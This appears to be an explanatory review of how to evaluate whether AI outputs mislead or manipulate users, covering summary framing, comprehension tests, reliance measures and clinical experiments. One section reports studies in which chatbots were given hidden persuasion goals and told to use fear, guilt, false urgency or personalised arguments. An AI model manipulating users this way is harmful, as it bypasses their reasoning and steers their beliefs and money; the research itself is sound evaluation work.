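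Evaluators can choose in advance which groups they are concerned about and report results for each. Counting everyone whose answer got worse is less reliable, because some people would give a worse answer the second time anyway. A control group that answers twice without seeing the statement would show how often that happens. Judged group by group, the chatbot's answer to the traveller was probably not misleading for most customers, who would have read to the end of the sentence, but it might be for people who skim on their phones.

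The evaluator must also choose what to compare the output with. Tarsney's definition of deception uses the user's earlier beliefs as the baseline. A pessimist who thought that the fund's investors kept only 2% would believe 8% after reading the sentence. That is closer to the true 6%, so by this definition the sentence does not deceive her. But she would have believed the correct figure if the chatbot had added "before a 2% fee", so the sentence informed her less well than an equally simple alternative. For a company deciding between two versions of an answer, the comparison with an alternative is more useful.

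A shift can also be too small to matter, and the definition sets no minimum. With enough participants, an experiment will detect a change of half a percentage point in people's estimates, but a change that small may affect nobody's decision. For someone torn between two funds, a small change could settle the choice. It therefore makes sense to measure choices as well as beliefs, and to decide before the study how large a difference would count. A legal standard such as "fair, clear and not misleading" doesn't specify that threshold. Measuring the direction of a shift isn't enough either, because a statement can push someone past her informed view. If she would settle on 60% with all the facts, a statement that takes her from 50% to 90% leaves her further from that view than before.

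Omissions are harder to judge, since every answer leaves something out. An evaluator can test one by adding the missing fact to the answer and checking whether the user's beliefs or choices change. Adding the fee would probably change them, while adding the fund manager's name would not. If the user already believed that the fund charged no fees, the chatbot's omission leaves her mistaken but no further from the truth, so it isn't deceptive in Tarsney's sense. Thormann's definition covers such cases if the system aims to prevent her from learning the truth. The simplest way for an effect-based test to cover them is to compare the answer with one that includes the fact. How much an omission matters still depends on the field, since a missing warning sign can kill a patient, while teachers often simplify on purpose.

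Finally, someone has to decide what a well-informed user would believe. Tarsney leaves this to the user, but evaluators still choose which information to show her. The public record may also be too narrow, since it would not obviously include her own test results or insurance contract, which she needs to judge advice about them. If a manufacturer conceals a defect, a buyer who has read everything available to the public will still think the product is safe. Under this definition, the manufacturer's chatbot could then tell her the product is safe without deceiving her.

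The user might also reason badly, and reject a well-established medical finding even after reading all the evidence at leisure. A correct statement that convinced her of the finding would then count as deceptive, because it would move her away from the view she would endorse. This is a drawback of keeping the opinions of developers and regulators out of the standard. Evaluators can avoid it when a question has a checkable answer, such as what a fund charges, by using that answer as the benchmark. The Oxford team did something similar with its doctors' lists of relevant conditions. A question such as how much risk to take with one's savings has no checkable answer, so the best benchmark available is probably what the user would choose when well informed.

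### When a summary changes the tone

A summary has to leave things out, and what remains can give a different impression from the original. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens and whether it affects what people would buy. The researchers had LLMs summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted a change of framing when the two labels differed. This happened in 26.42% of cases, averaged across all the models tested.

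In the purchase experiment, Alessa and colleagues had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or LLM summaries of reviews. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that participants said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases after reading a summary and in 52.3% after reading an original review. The gap is about 31 percentage points, a relative increase of 60%, though the published abstract describes it as 32% more likely. Alessa and colleagues told the paper's peer reviewers that people were also willing to pay 4.5% more for the same product.

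These results apply to a small and unusual set of summaries. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the researchers chose examples with extreme changes. Every summary in the experiment had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, breaks down the changes for four of the models. For all four, the most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral, by a wide margin for one of them. Changes from neutral or negative to positive made up only about 4% of reviews for each model. The experiment is therefore evidence that such summaries can sway buyers, but most summaries would not have this effect.

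A change of label also doesn't always mean that a summary is misleading. In one example from the earlier version, a customer praises a tablet at length, complains about its storage, and ends by saying they are returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary mentions the good points, the complaints and the return, but received a negative label. Someone deciding whether to buy the tablet would arguably learn the same thing from the review and the summary.

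Some of the changes may be labelling errors. When Alessa and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's labels for 500 reviews with the customers' star ratings, 92% matched. If errors in labelling a review and its summary were independent, about 15% of pairs would have at least one wrong label. The earlier version reports framing changes at roughly that rate for three of its four models on product reviews. Because a summary resembles its source, the errors probably often coincide, so the true share of pairs with a wrong label should be lower.

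One peer reviewer objected that the study didn't compare the LLM summaries with summaries by humans, who also choose what to emphasise, and asked whether a 10% rate of changes would be acceptable. The researchers replied that they wanted to inform decisions about deploying LLMs at a scale where human summarisers aren't feasible. That is a fair reason to measure LLMs, but it doesn't establish how many changes a shop should tolerate, and the researchers agreed that this threshold remains unknown.

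The purchase experiment is also limited as a test of misleading output because it treats the original review as the benchmark, and one customer's opinion leaves out much of the relevant information. If a product is better than an unhappy customer suggests, a rosier summary could misrepresent that customer and still lead people towards the choice they would make after reading a hundred reviews. The summaries were also much shorter than the originals. A group that read short summaries with the original framing would have shown how much of the difference came from length.

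Most of the models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3, were old or small even by 2025 standards. Two newer models added during peer review, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B, changed the framing of product reviews in 27.8% and 26.5% of cases. They did so more often than three of the four original models, so newer models did not automatically do better.

### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

The LLMs in that study had no instructions to sway anyone, but Google DeepMind has tested what happens when a model does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's propensity (how often it uses manipulative tactics) from its efficacy (how much it changes what people believe or do).

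One account defines manipulation by its process, as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's ability to reason. On this view, an attempt at manipulation is harmful even if it fails. Tarsney prefers to judge the outcome. He points out that people may also skip deliberation when they take the word of a very reliable adviser, and end up with beliefs and choices they would endorse on reflection.

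Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 model, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others had at least five exchanges with the chatbot, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. In one version, the researchers instructed it to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. Everyone then gave their view again and decided whether to act on it.

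In the finance task, participants divided a hypothetical $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a stable fund and a riskier one with higher potential returns. They read arguments for one of the funds, chosen at random, from either the chatbot or the cards. After choosing a final split, they could stake a small bonus on their strategy or ask to speak to a financial adviser. Participants learned only at the end that the funds did not exist and that no bonuses had been invested.

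To measure propensity, the researchers had an LLM look for eight tactics in the chatbot's replies, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. They did this only for public policy, where they had checked the LLM's judgements against human ones. The chatbot used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only the goal.

The chatbot version with manipulative instructions gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the version with only a goal, but it was not reliably more persuasive. In public policy, both versions strengthened people's beliefs and got them to sign a petition more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between the versions. In finance, both were more effective than the cards at changing beliefs and getting people to stake their bonus. The version with manipulative instructions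 did better than the other only at strengthening beliefs that participants already held. In health, where people chose between two food supplements, only the version with manipulative instructions reversed preferences more often than the cards did. The version with only a goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing preference.

Individual tactics also had mixed results. People were less likely to change their beliefs when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups. These are correlations, and the chatbot may have appealed to fear and guilt because people were already resisting. The comparison between the two versions is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the versions at random.

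Counting manipulative phrases in transcripts would therefore have been a poor guide to how many people the chatbot swayed, much as exam scores were a poor guide to users' performance in the Oxford trial. Simulated users would not have solved the problem, because the chatbot used manipulative tactics more often with them than with real people. Results from one country or subject also did not carry over reliably to others. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

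Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts every change in the intended direction, including changes that resulted from good arguments, so a high score doesn't show that the chatbot misled people. Someone who moved money to the stable fund because the chatbot explained the risks well would count as a success, and so would someone who moved it because the chatbot frightened them. Since the researchers picked the direction at random and invented the funds, there was no right split to compare people's choices with. To find out whether the chatbot misled them, an evaluator could use real funds and show some participants the full fees, risks and past returns, with time to study them. The split they chose would provide a benchmark for everyone else's.

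## Testing what users have understood

After deciding what a well-informed user would believe, an evaluator has to find out what real users believe, usually by giving them tasks. People can pass any of these tasks for the wrong reasons, which differ by task.

### Recalling, explaining and applying

The simplest task is a recall question, such as asking the traveller with the cancelled flight how many days she has to file her claim. If she can't say, she either didn't notice the deadline in the answer or forgot it. If she says 30, she has probably read that part of the answer, but she may think the 30-day limit is only a recommendation. She may also have copied the number from the screen or, if the question was multiple choice with four options, guessed it, which has a one-in-four chance of being right.

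Asking a user to explain her answer in her own words shows more of her reasoning than the answer alone. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an AI that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. One explanation charted how much each fact about the applicant had raised or lowered the score. Another drew a curve for each fact, showing how the score would change if only that fact changed. When the researchers asked which facts had mattered most to the applicant's score, all nine tried to read the answer from the slope or shape of the curves, which don't contain it. A user could name the right fact this way by luck, and only her reasons would reveal that she had misread the curves.

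A user can pass this test by repeating the AI's phrases, so graders have to decide beforehand which points an explanation must contain. Explaining can also change how people think. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which 11 people thought aloud while they judged the fat content of meals with an AI's help. Eight preferred explanations that showed pictures of similar meals. In an online experiment with the same task but no talking, most people preferred lists of ingredients. The researchers suspect that talking made people think harder about the explanations. But the 11 were mostly graduate students, and the online participants were recruited differently, so talking may not be the only reason for the difference.

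Asking about a changed case tests whether people can use what they read. The traveller should be able to say that a claim filed on day 31 will fail. She should also realise that she can't tell from the chatbot's answer whether the same deadline applies to lost luggage. Many comprehension tests leave out questions that can't be answered from the text, but Xuan and colleagues built their main experiment around them.

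In that experiment, 316 people saw either the chart or the curves for two sample applicants. One group saw only the explanation. Another could also question a chatbot, which told them when a question went beyond what the explanation could show, and why. A third group used the full system, Explanation Navigator, whose chatbot did the same and then offered an explanation that could answer the question. The researchers then took the chatbots away and asked everyone ten questions about two new applicants, whose explanations were on the screen. Only four could be answered from the explanations. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

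| Correct answers | Answerable questions (chart) | Unanswerable questions (chart) | Unanswerable questions (curves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that pointed out limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Explanation Navigator | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Without a chatbot, people answered two-thirds of the answerable questions about the chart, but they mostly failed to notice when a question couldn't be answered from it. Testing them only on answerable questions would have suggested that they understood the chart fairly well.

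Someone who chose "cannot tell" every time on this test would get six out of ten without understanding the explanations, which beats the explanation-only group's average of 49.3% for the chart and 40.1% for the curves. The chatbot groups also did better on the answerable questions, so they did not simply learn to choose "cannot tell". But they may have learned something narrower than how the explanations work. More than three-quarters of the questions they put to the chatbots went beyond what the explanation could show, and the test covered the same kinds of information. A participant who had heard that the chart can't predict the effect of a higher income could repeat this for a new applicant without understanding why.

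The chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the explanation-only group, so some of their gains may come from the extra time. The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer because their users spent about the same amount of time. The test came right after the conversations, so it doesn't show how much people would remember later. Remembering the material later matters most in education, where tests usually follow practice and allow no help.

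### Spotting a planted error

Evaluators can also give people a faulty suggestion and see whether they object. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, published an experiment of this kind in February 2025. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) had 8,860 UK adults judge five credit applications as if they were the applicant. Participants saw the applicant's details, the lender's decision and an explanation of how an algorithm had contributed to it. They could accept or challenge each decision. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for correct answers.

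Each participant saw one of four types of explanation:

- A data overview listed all the information available to the algorithm, with its source and the average for past applicants. It didn't say which items the algorithm had used.
- A factor explanation listed only the items the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it made approval more or less likely.
- A combined explanation added the sources and averages to the factor explanation.
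- A combined explanation with a rule also gave the exact rule behind the decision. In one example from the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the rule was to accept applicants with no debt-collection accounts and no late payments in the last 24 months.

Two of the five decisions were correct, one an acceptance and one a rejection. The other three were wrongful rejections with two kinds of planted error. In one case, the algorithm used the wrong data, counting a debt-collection account that didn't exist according to the applicant's profile. In the other two, the data were right but the logic was flawed. The algorithm rejected someone who earned £180,000 and used only 11% of their available credit, because it based its decision only on debt-collection accounts. It rejected someone else without taking into account their income of £280,000.

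The table gives percentages for the data overview and differences from it, in percentage points, for the other explanations.

| | Data overview | Factors | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Correct on all five decisions, on average | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
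| Found the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked were more confident and more satisfied with the information, but on average their judgement was worse. The effect depended heavily on the type of error. Two of the three fuller explanations slightly helped people notice wrong data, but all three made them less likely to object to flawed logic.

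Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the algorithm's logic checked whether the lender had followed it and didn't ask whether it made sense. Another possible reason is that only the data overview set the applicant's income of £280,000 beside the average for past applicants, about £43,000, where the difference is hard to miss. But spelling out the logic also did some harm by itself. The two combined explanations differed only in whether they included the rule, and adding it cut correct challenges from 71% to 59% when the algorithm relied on one factor, and from 36% to 31% when it ignored income.

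Participants also answered comprehension questions, but correct answers to these can show little about understanding. In the data-overview group, 67% correctly identified the factor that mattered most to the algorithm. The share was 16 to 18 percentage points higher in the other groups, but their explanations labelled that factor "Most important", so they could simply copy the answer. These groups were also worse than the data-overview group at noticing when the algorithm gave that factor too much weight. All groups did poorly on a question about the algorithm's role. Every explanation said that the tool compared applicants with other people and flagged risky applications for staff, but only 46% of the data-overview group chose this description from the options, and the share was 12 points lower in the group shown the rule.

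Participants can also pass an error-spotting test without understanding the explanations. Someone who accepted the one approval and challenged all four rejections would have scored 80% without reading any explanations, which is higher than the average in three of the four groups. Participants weren't doing this, since over 90% in every group accepted the correct rejection. Still, an average score is weak evidence of understanding when most of the rejections are wrong. It helps to include plenty of correct suggestions as well as faulty ones, and to report the results for each kind separately, as Belton and colleagues did.

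Their confidence measure is weaker evidence. It was a single question about how confident people felt about challenging decisions they thought were wrong. Someone can be sure that she would speak up about an error but have no idea whether she would notice one. An evaluator can compare confidence with correctness more directly by asking "How sure are you?" after every answer and checking whether people are right in about 80% of the cases where they say they are 80% sure. This shows whether users know when to seek a second opinion, but not whether they understand the subject, because someone who knows nothing about it can guess among four options, report being 25% sure, and be perfectly calibrated.

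### Measuring how far advice moves people

When people give an answer both before and after the advice, an evaluator can measure how much they changed it. For numerical answers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a patient thinks a drug has a 40% chance of causing side effects, an AI estimates 60%, and she revises her estimate to 55%. The weight she gives the advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75, so she moved three-quarters of the way to the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

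Whether a weight of 0.75 is good depends on how accurate the advice is. If the true figure is 60%, her error shrank from 20 points to 5. If it is 40%, she was right at first and is now 15 points out. If it is 50%, her error shrank from 10 points to 5, but a weight of 0.5 would have given her the exact figure. A user who copies the advice without reading the reasons scores 1, and one who understands the subject well enough to see that the advice is wrong should score 0.

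The formula also has arithmetic problems. When the advice matches the initial answer, it divides by zero, so it can't measure the effect of advice that confirms what someone already thought. When the two are close, small changes produce huge weights. For example, a patient who starts at 40%, hears 41% and ends at 45% scores 5. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or that half the users copied it and the other half ignored it. Some versions of the formula use absolute values, so if the advice was 60%, a patient who moved away from it, from 40% to 35%, would get the same 0.25 as one who moved from 40% to 45%.

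For yes-or-no decisions the weight can only be 0 or 1, which makes it much less informative. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures for such decisions, based on whether the user's first answer, the AI's advice and the user's final answer were each right or wrong. This gives eight patterns. In four of them, the user and the AI initially disagree. Many studies of reliance leave out the other four, in which both are initially right or both wrong.

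Their measure of appropriate reliance is the share of all cases in which the user did one of the following:

- switched from a wrong answer to correct advice
- kept a correct answer despite wrong advice
- reached the correct answer although both had started out wrong
- became more confident in a correct answer that the AI shared
- became less confident in a wrong answer that the AI shared

Some of this would happen by luck. Campagner and colleagues therefore calculate the share to expect if the user's decisions had nothing to do with the AI's, and define

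appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − observed share) / (1 − expected share).

A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative score is worse than chance. Another measure, the influence index, is the user's agreement with the AI after the advice minus their agreement before it, both corrected for chance. It rises whenever users move towards the AI, whether or not the AI is right.

The measures were applied to four studies, in which 12 radiologists read knee scans, 7 orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures, 21 medical professionals read heart traces, and 274 endoscopy specialists and trainees assessed short videos.

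| | Knee MRI | Spine X-ray | Heart traces | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI | 71% | 72% | 79% | 81% |
| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Appropriate influence | −0.59 | −0.22 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

Doctors in the knee and spine studies ended up agreeing with the AI at almost the same rate, but the radiologists changed just 6% of their answers after seeing its advice, while the orthopaedists changed 24%. The radiologists agreed with the AI no more often after the advice than before, and when they were wrong and the AI was right, they usually kept their own answer. Research on reliance often uses agreement rates, and this comparison is a good reason not to use them alone.

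Appropriate influence is harder to interpret. In the spine study, the odds of a correct decision doubled with the AI's help, yet the score was negative. The way the score treats confidence may explain this. When doctor and AI are both right, the case counts as appropriate only if the doctor's confidence rises, so a doctor who was already certain gets no credit, nor does one whose confidence simply stays the same. But the calculation of chance assumes that confidence always changes, rising half the time and falling half the time. A negative score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the advice did harm, and evaluators should report it alongside accuracy before and after the advice.

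### Opinions of the AI, felt influence and changed decisions

Users may change their decisions without changing their opinion of the AI. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) measured decisions and opinions separately, along with whether people noticed the AI's influence. In the study, 240 US adults with some investing experience ranked three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an assistant running on GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, and then ranked them again. The assistant argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance.

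For half the participants, chosen at random, the assistant tied its arguments to their values and to facts about their lives, such as their job, age or income. It used the same evidence about the companies for everyone. Of the people who heard personalised arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. They didn't rate the assistant as significantly more correct, intelligent, likeable or trustworthy, but they did report feeling more influenced (an average of 5.20 on a seven-point scale, against 4.46). The researchers also varied whether the assistant matched each person's communication style, and found no clear effect on decisions or opinions.

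The question about influence picked up the effect of the personalised arguments, which a satisfaction survey would have missed. But people answered it after their second ranking, so those who had changed their ranking may have inferred from the change that the assistant had influenced them, too late for this awareness to protect them. Their answers therefore don't show that they knew about the influence at the time and went along with it.

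Rahman and colleagues adapted the weight of advice to rankings. They added up how many places each company in a participant's ranking would have to move to match the assistant's, then calculated what share of that distance the participant covered. Someone who starts with the exact reverse of the assistant's ranking is four places away, and if she ends up two places away, she has covered half the distance. By this measure, too, personalised arguments moved people further. The calculation had to exclude 35 people who agreed with the assistant from the start.

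However, people's ratings of how likely they were to invest in each company shifted towards the assistant's view by almost the same amount with personalised arguments (27.6 points) as without (27.4). Personalisation may therefore have mattered mainly when people found two companies nearly equal. The companies could reasonably be ranked in any order, so, as with Google DeepMind's invented funds, moving towards the assistant's view was neither a mistake nor an improvement.

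### Do the tests predict real decisions?

In their 2020 study, Buçinca and colleagues mainly aimed to test two shortcuts that were common in research on AI explanations. One was the proxy task, in which people predict the AI's output instead of making a decision themselves. The other was asking people which system they trust or prefer.

Two online experiments used the same 24 pictures of meals and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted whether the AI would classify a meal as exceeding a certain share of fat. In the realistic task, people judged for themselves whether a meal exceeded that share, and 65 of them received both recommendations and explanations. Everyone who received explanations saw both pictures of similar meals and lists of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

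In the proxy task, people were equally accurate with both types of explanation, and 62% preferred the pictures. In the realistic task, 63% preferred the lists, even though, when the AI was wrong, people gave the correct answer only 48% of the time with lists, compared with 63% with pictures. The proxy task's accuracy scores did not show this difference. Buçinca and colleagues think the results differed because people have to study an AI's explanation to predict its answer, but can skip that effort and accept the answer when they are making a decision.

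The result comes from one simple task and predates today's chatbots, although the researchers repeated both experiments with the same main findings. They also concede that realistic tests take more time and money and could slow research down. Xuan and colleagues defend comprehension tests differently, arguing that they complement tests of decisions by showing whether a good decision rests on a valid reading of the explanation. This seems right. In the FCA experiment, comprehension scores favoured the factor explanation on two of the three questions, while decision scores favoured the data overview, so evaluators need both kinds of test. Buçinca and colleagues' criticism is decisive only against studies that use the cheaper test in place of the realistic one.

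### Could participants have known the best decision?

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) also object to the realistic tests in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*. They argue that before researchers conclude that people decided badly, they should check whether a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best decision from the information participants received. Of 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 concluded that people's decisions were flawed in some way. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one version of the experiment.

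One of their examples is a study in which people see a weather forecast and decide whether to take an umbrella. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, and a participant loses 10 points for getting wet and 2 for carrying an umbrella. Without the umbrella she loses 0.3 × 10 = 3 points on average, so she should take it. If getting wet loses her only 5 points, she loses 1.5 on average without the umbrella and should leave it at home. A participant who doesn't know the points can't tell which choice is better, and researchers can't distinguish a poor decision from a different guess about the goal.

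In general, the best action *a* is the one with the highest expected score, E[*S*(*a*, *θ*)], where *θ* is the unknown fact, such as whether it will rain, and *S* is the rule that scores each action once the fact is known. To find this action, participants need to know the scoring rule, roughly how common each outcome is, and how the information they see relates to the outcome.

The FCA experiment meets this standard only in part. Participants could spot wrong data by checking it against the applicant's profile. When the logic was flawed, the correct answer depended on the researchers' model for predicting missed payments, but participants had to rely on their own sense of who is creditworthy. It isn't obviously irrational to think that recent debt-collection accounts outweigh a high salary. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the explanations changed how often people challenged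 these rejections, but weaker evidence that people who accepted the rejections reasoned badly.

This objection does not much weaken the comparison between explanations. Because the researchers assigned people at random, each group should have started with a similar mix of views about creditworthiness. The explanations may have changed those views, but that would be part of their effect. Supplying a scoring rule would make the test less realistic, since real applicants never receive one. But Hullman and colleagues accept a set of past cases with known outcomes as an approximation of complete information. The FCA could instead have shown participants a sample of earlier borrowers with their incomes, debts and missed payments.

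Comprehension questions mostly avoid the problem, because the material determines the right answer. The traveller can work out what happens to a claim filed on day 31 without knowing how likely her insurer is to pay or how much the money matters to her.

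## Comparing decisions made under different AI responses

A comprehension test shows what a user believes after reading an answer, but not whether the answer caused that belief. The traveller who missed the 30-day deadline might have missed it however the chatbot worded its reply, or she might have filed on time if the reply had stated the deadline first. To find out, an evaluator needs a counterfactual response comparison, which compares what people believe or do after one AI response with what they would have believed or done after another response, or none.

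### One traveller, two answers

Statisticians describe the problem in terms of potential outcomes. Let *Y*(*r*) be 1 if a person decides correctly after response *r* and 0 if she doesn't. Response A begins by telling the traveller that she is covered, and response B begins with the deadline. The effect of giving her B instead of A is *Y*(B) − *Y*(A). If she would file on time only after B, the effect is 1 − 0 = 1. But the evaluator can't observe both outcomes, because a traveller who has read about the deadline can't go back to not knowing it.

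Random assignment solves this for groups. If chance decides who gets which response, the groups should be alike on average, so the difference between their results estimates the average of *Y*(B) − *Y*(A). If 85 of 100 people file on time after B and 70 of 100 after A, B raises the rate by an estimated 15 percentage points. This average can hide harm to a minority, because it would also be 15 points if B helped 25 people in every 100 and harmed 10. Dropouts can also distort the estimate. If a confusing answer makes the most confused people quit the study, the results from those who remain will make the answer seem clearer than it was.

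In a between-person design, each participant sees only one type of AI response, so the other types can't affect their decisions. But people differ a lot, so the evaluator needs many participants. In a within-person design, each participant sees several types on different cases. This requires fewer participants because each person's decisions are compared with their own, but someone who catches the AI in an absurd mistake may distrust its next answer even if it is correct.

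In a before-and-after design, participants answer the same case before and after seeing the AI's response. This shows who changed their mind, and measures such as the weight of advice require both answers. However, some people would change their answers even without seeing the AI's response, and asking for an initial answer can affect how much participants rely on the AI, as in the student drop-out task. Many experiments combine these designs.

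### Which responses to compare

Different comparisons answer different questions:

- **Advice or no AI:** does the AI help at all?
- **Right advice or none:** how much do people gain when the AI is right?
- **Wrong advice or none:** how much do they lose when it is wrong?
- **The same facts framed differently:** do tone, order or emphasis change the decision?
- **An omitted fact left out or restored:** would people choose another fund if the chatbot mentioned the fee?
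- **A recommendation or none:** are people better off if the AI sometimes declines to say what they should do?

The first three are connected by simple arithmetic. Suppose people decide correctly 60% of the time unaided, 80% after right advice and 40% after wrong advice. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, they will decide correctly in 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76% of cases, a gain of 16 points. If the AI is right only half the time, the result is 60% and the gain vanishes. In general, if *u* is people's accuracy unaided, *g* their accuracy after right advice and *b* after wrong advice, the AI helps only if its own accuracy is above

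(*u* − *b*) / (*g* − *b*).

The threshold is 87.5% for specialists who are right 75% of the time unaided but react to advice the same way as everyone else. The AI that raised the others' accuracy by 16 percentage points would raise theirs by one point.

The same numbers can be used to estimate how much declining to answer would help. If the AI stayed silent in the 10% of cases it would get wrong, and people did as well in those cases as they do unaided, they would be right 78% of the time overall instead of 76%. If the AI also stayed silent in another 10% of cases that it would have got right, their overall accuracy would fall back to 76%.

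The forecast of 76% assumes that the wrong advice in the experiment resembles the AI's real mistakes. If the experimenters make up obvious errors, participants will catch more of them than users would in practice. The AI may also fail on cases that people find easy. If people would get 95% of those cases right by themselves but only 40% with wrong advice, the advice lowers their accuracy by 55 points. An evaluator who knows only the overall baseline of 60% would estimate the drop at 20 points.

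### Nurses and misleading predictions

Researchers found harm of this kind in a study of nurses, which they describe in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They had 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses review ten historical intensive care cases and rate their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. The participants worked without AI, with an AI prediction of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI annotations on the patient's vital signs, or with both.

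Compared with working without AI, nurses did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The researchers measured performance by how well nurses' concern separated emergencies from other patients, so a 100% drop presumably means that nurses were equally worried about both. Annotations alone had similar but weaker effects, and adding them to the prediction made no significant difference.

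The algorithm struggled with some cases that unaided nurses found easy, so the two should in theory have complemented each other. But nurses who saw a misleading prediction often got the easy cases wrong too. The percentages describe the extremes, so averaging them wouldn't show whether the tool would do more good than harm on a ward. That depends on how often its predictions are misleading, which can't be established from ten selected cases. The researchers recommend reporting results separately for cases where the AI performs well, moderately or badly.

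### Doctors and sepsis

Advice can also change decisions without anyone following it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors must decide how much fluid to give a patient and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI looks up 100 similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them.

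The researchers first tested the AI's recommendations without any users, on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, the recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions. But this advantage disappeared when patients had many abnormal test results or when the plausible treatments were very different, which is when doctors would most want help.

In the United States, 228 critical care physicians each decided on four to six such complex cases, choosing from 14 to 16 treatment plans. Five specialists had rated every plan without seeing the AI's output, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to one of three advice formats. "Recommended Treatment" showed the AI's top choice, "Options to Consider" its best two or three, and "Options to Avoid" its worst one to three. Each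 doctor also decided one randomly selected case without AI, and these decisions served as the baseline.

| | Doctors chose an optimal plan | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. No format differed significantly from having no AI, although the single recommendation came close. The researchers had expected the less prescriptive formats to protect doctors from bad advice by leaving them more room to think, but the results did not support this.

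Doctors who saw Options to Consider chose a plan that the AI had mentioned in 38.5% of cases. Unaided doctors chose those same plans in 15.6%, so a study without a baseline would have overstated the AI's influence. The share rose from 29.7% to 57.2% when the advice was good and from 1.8% to 17.8% when it was poor. These increases did not differ significantly, which suggests that doctors couldn't tell good lists from poor ones. Options to Avoid also misled doctors, and when the AI warned against a good plan, the share who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

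The single recommendation also made doctors more likely to choose the plan it named (26.8%, up from 8.0%), again with no significant difference between good and poor advice. It affected how often they chose other plans too. For a previously healthy woman with a kidney infection and low blood pressure, a plan to add a vasopressor only if fluid didn't help was 24 percentage points more common among doctors who saw the recommendation. The AI could not have suggested this plan, because its treatment options included no conditional plans. A study that recorded only whether doctors followed the advice would have counted the doctors who chose this plan as rejecting it.

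Sivaraman and colleagues call a plan "adjacent" if it matches the recommendation on either fluid or vasopressors and is one step away on the other. The share of doctors choosing an adjacent plan fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor. That increase was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two changes was. When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. The researchers conclude that doctors improved weak advice selectively, probably because a surprising recommendation made them reassess the patient. Of the seven participants who wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the case, five had seen a single recommendation.

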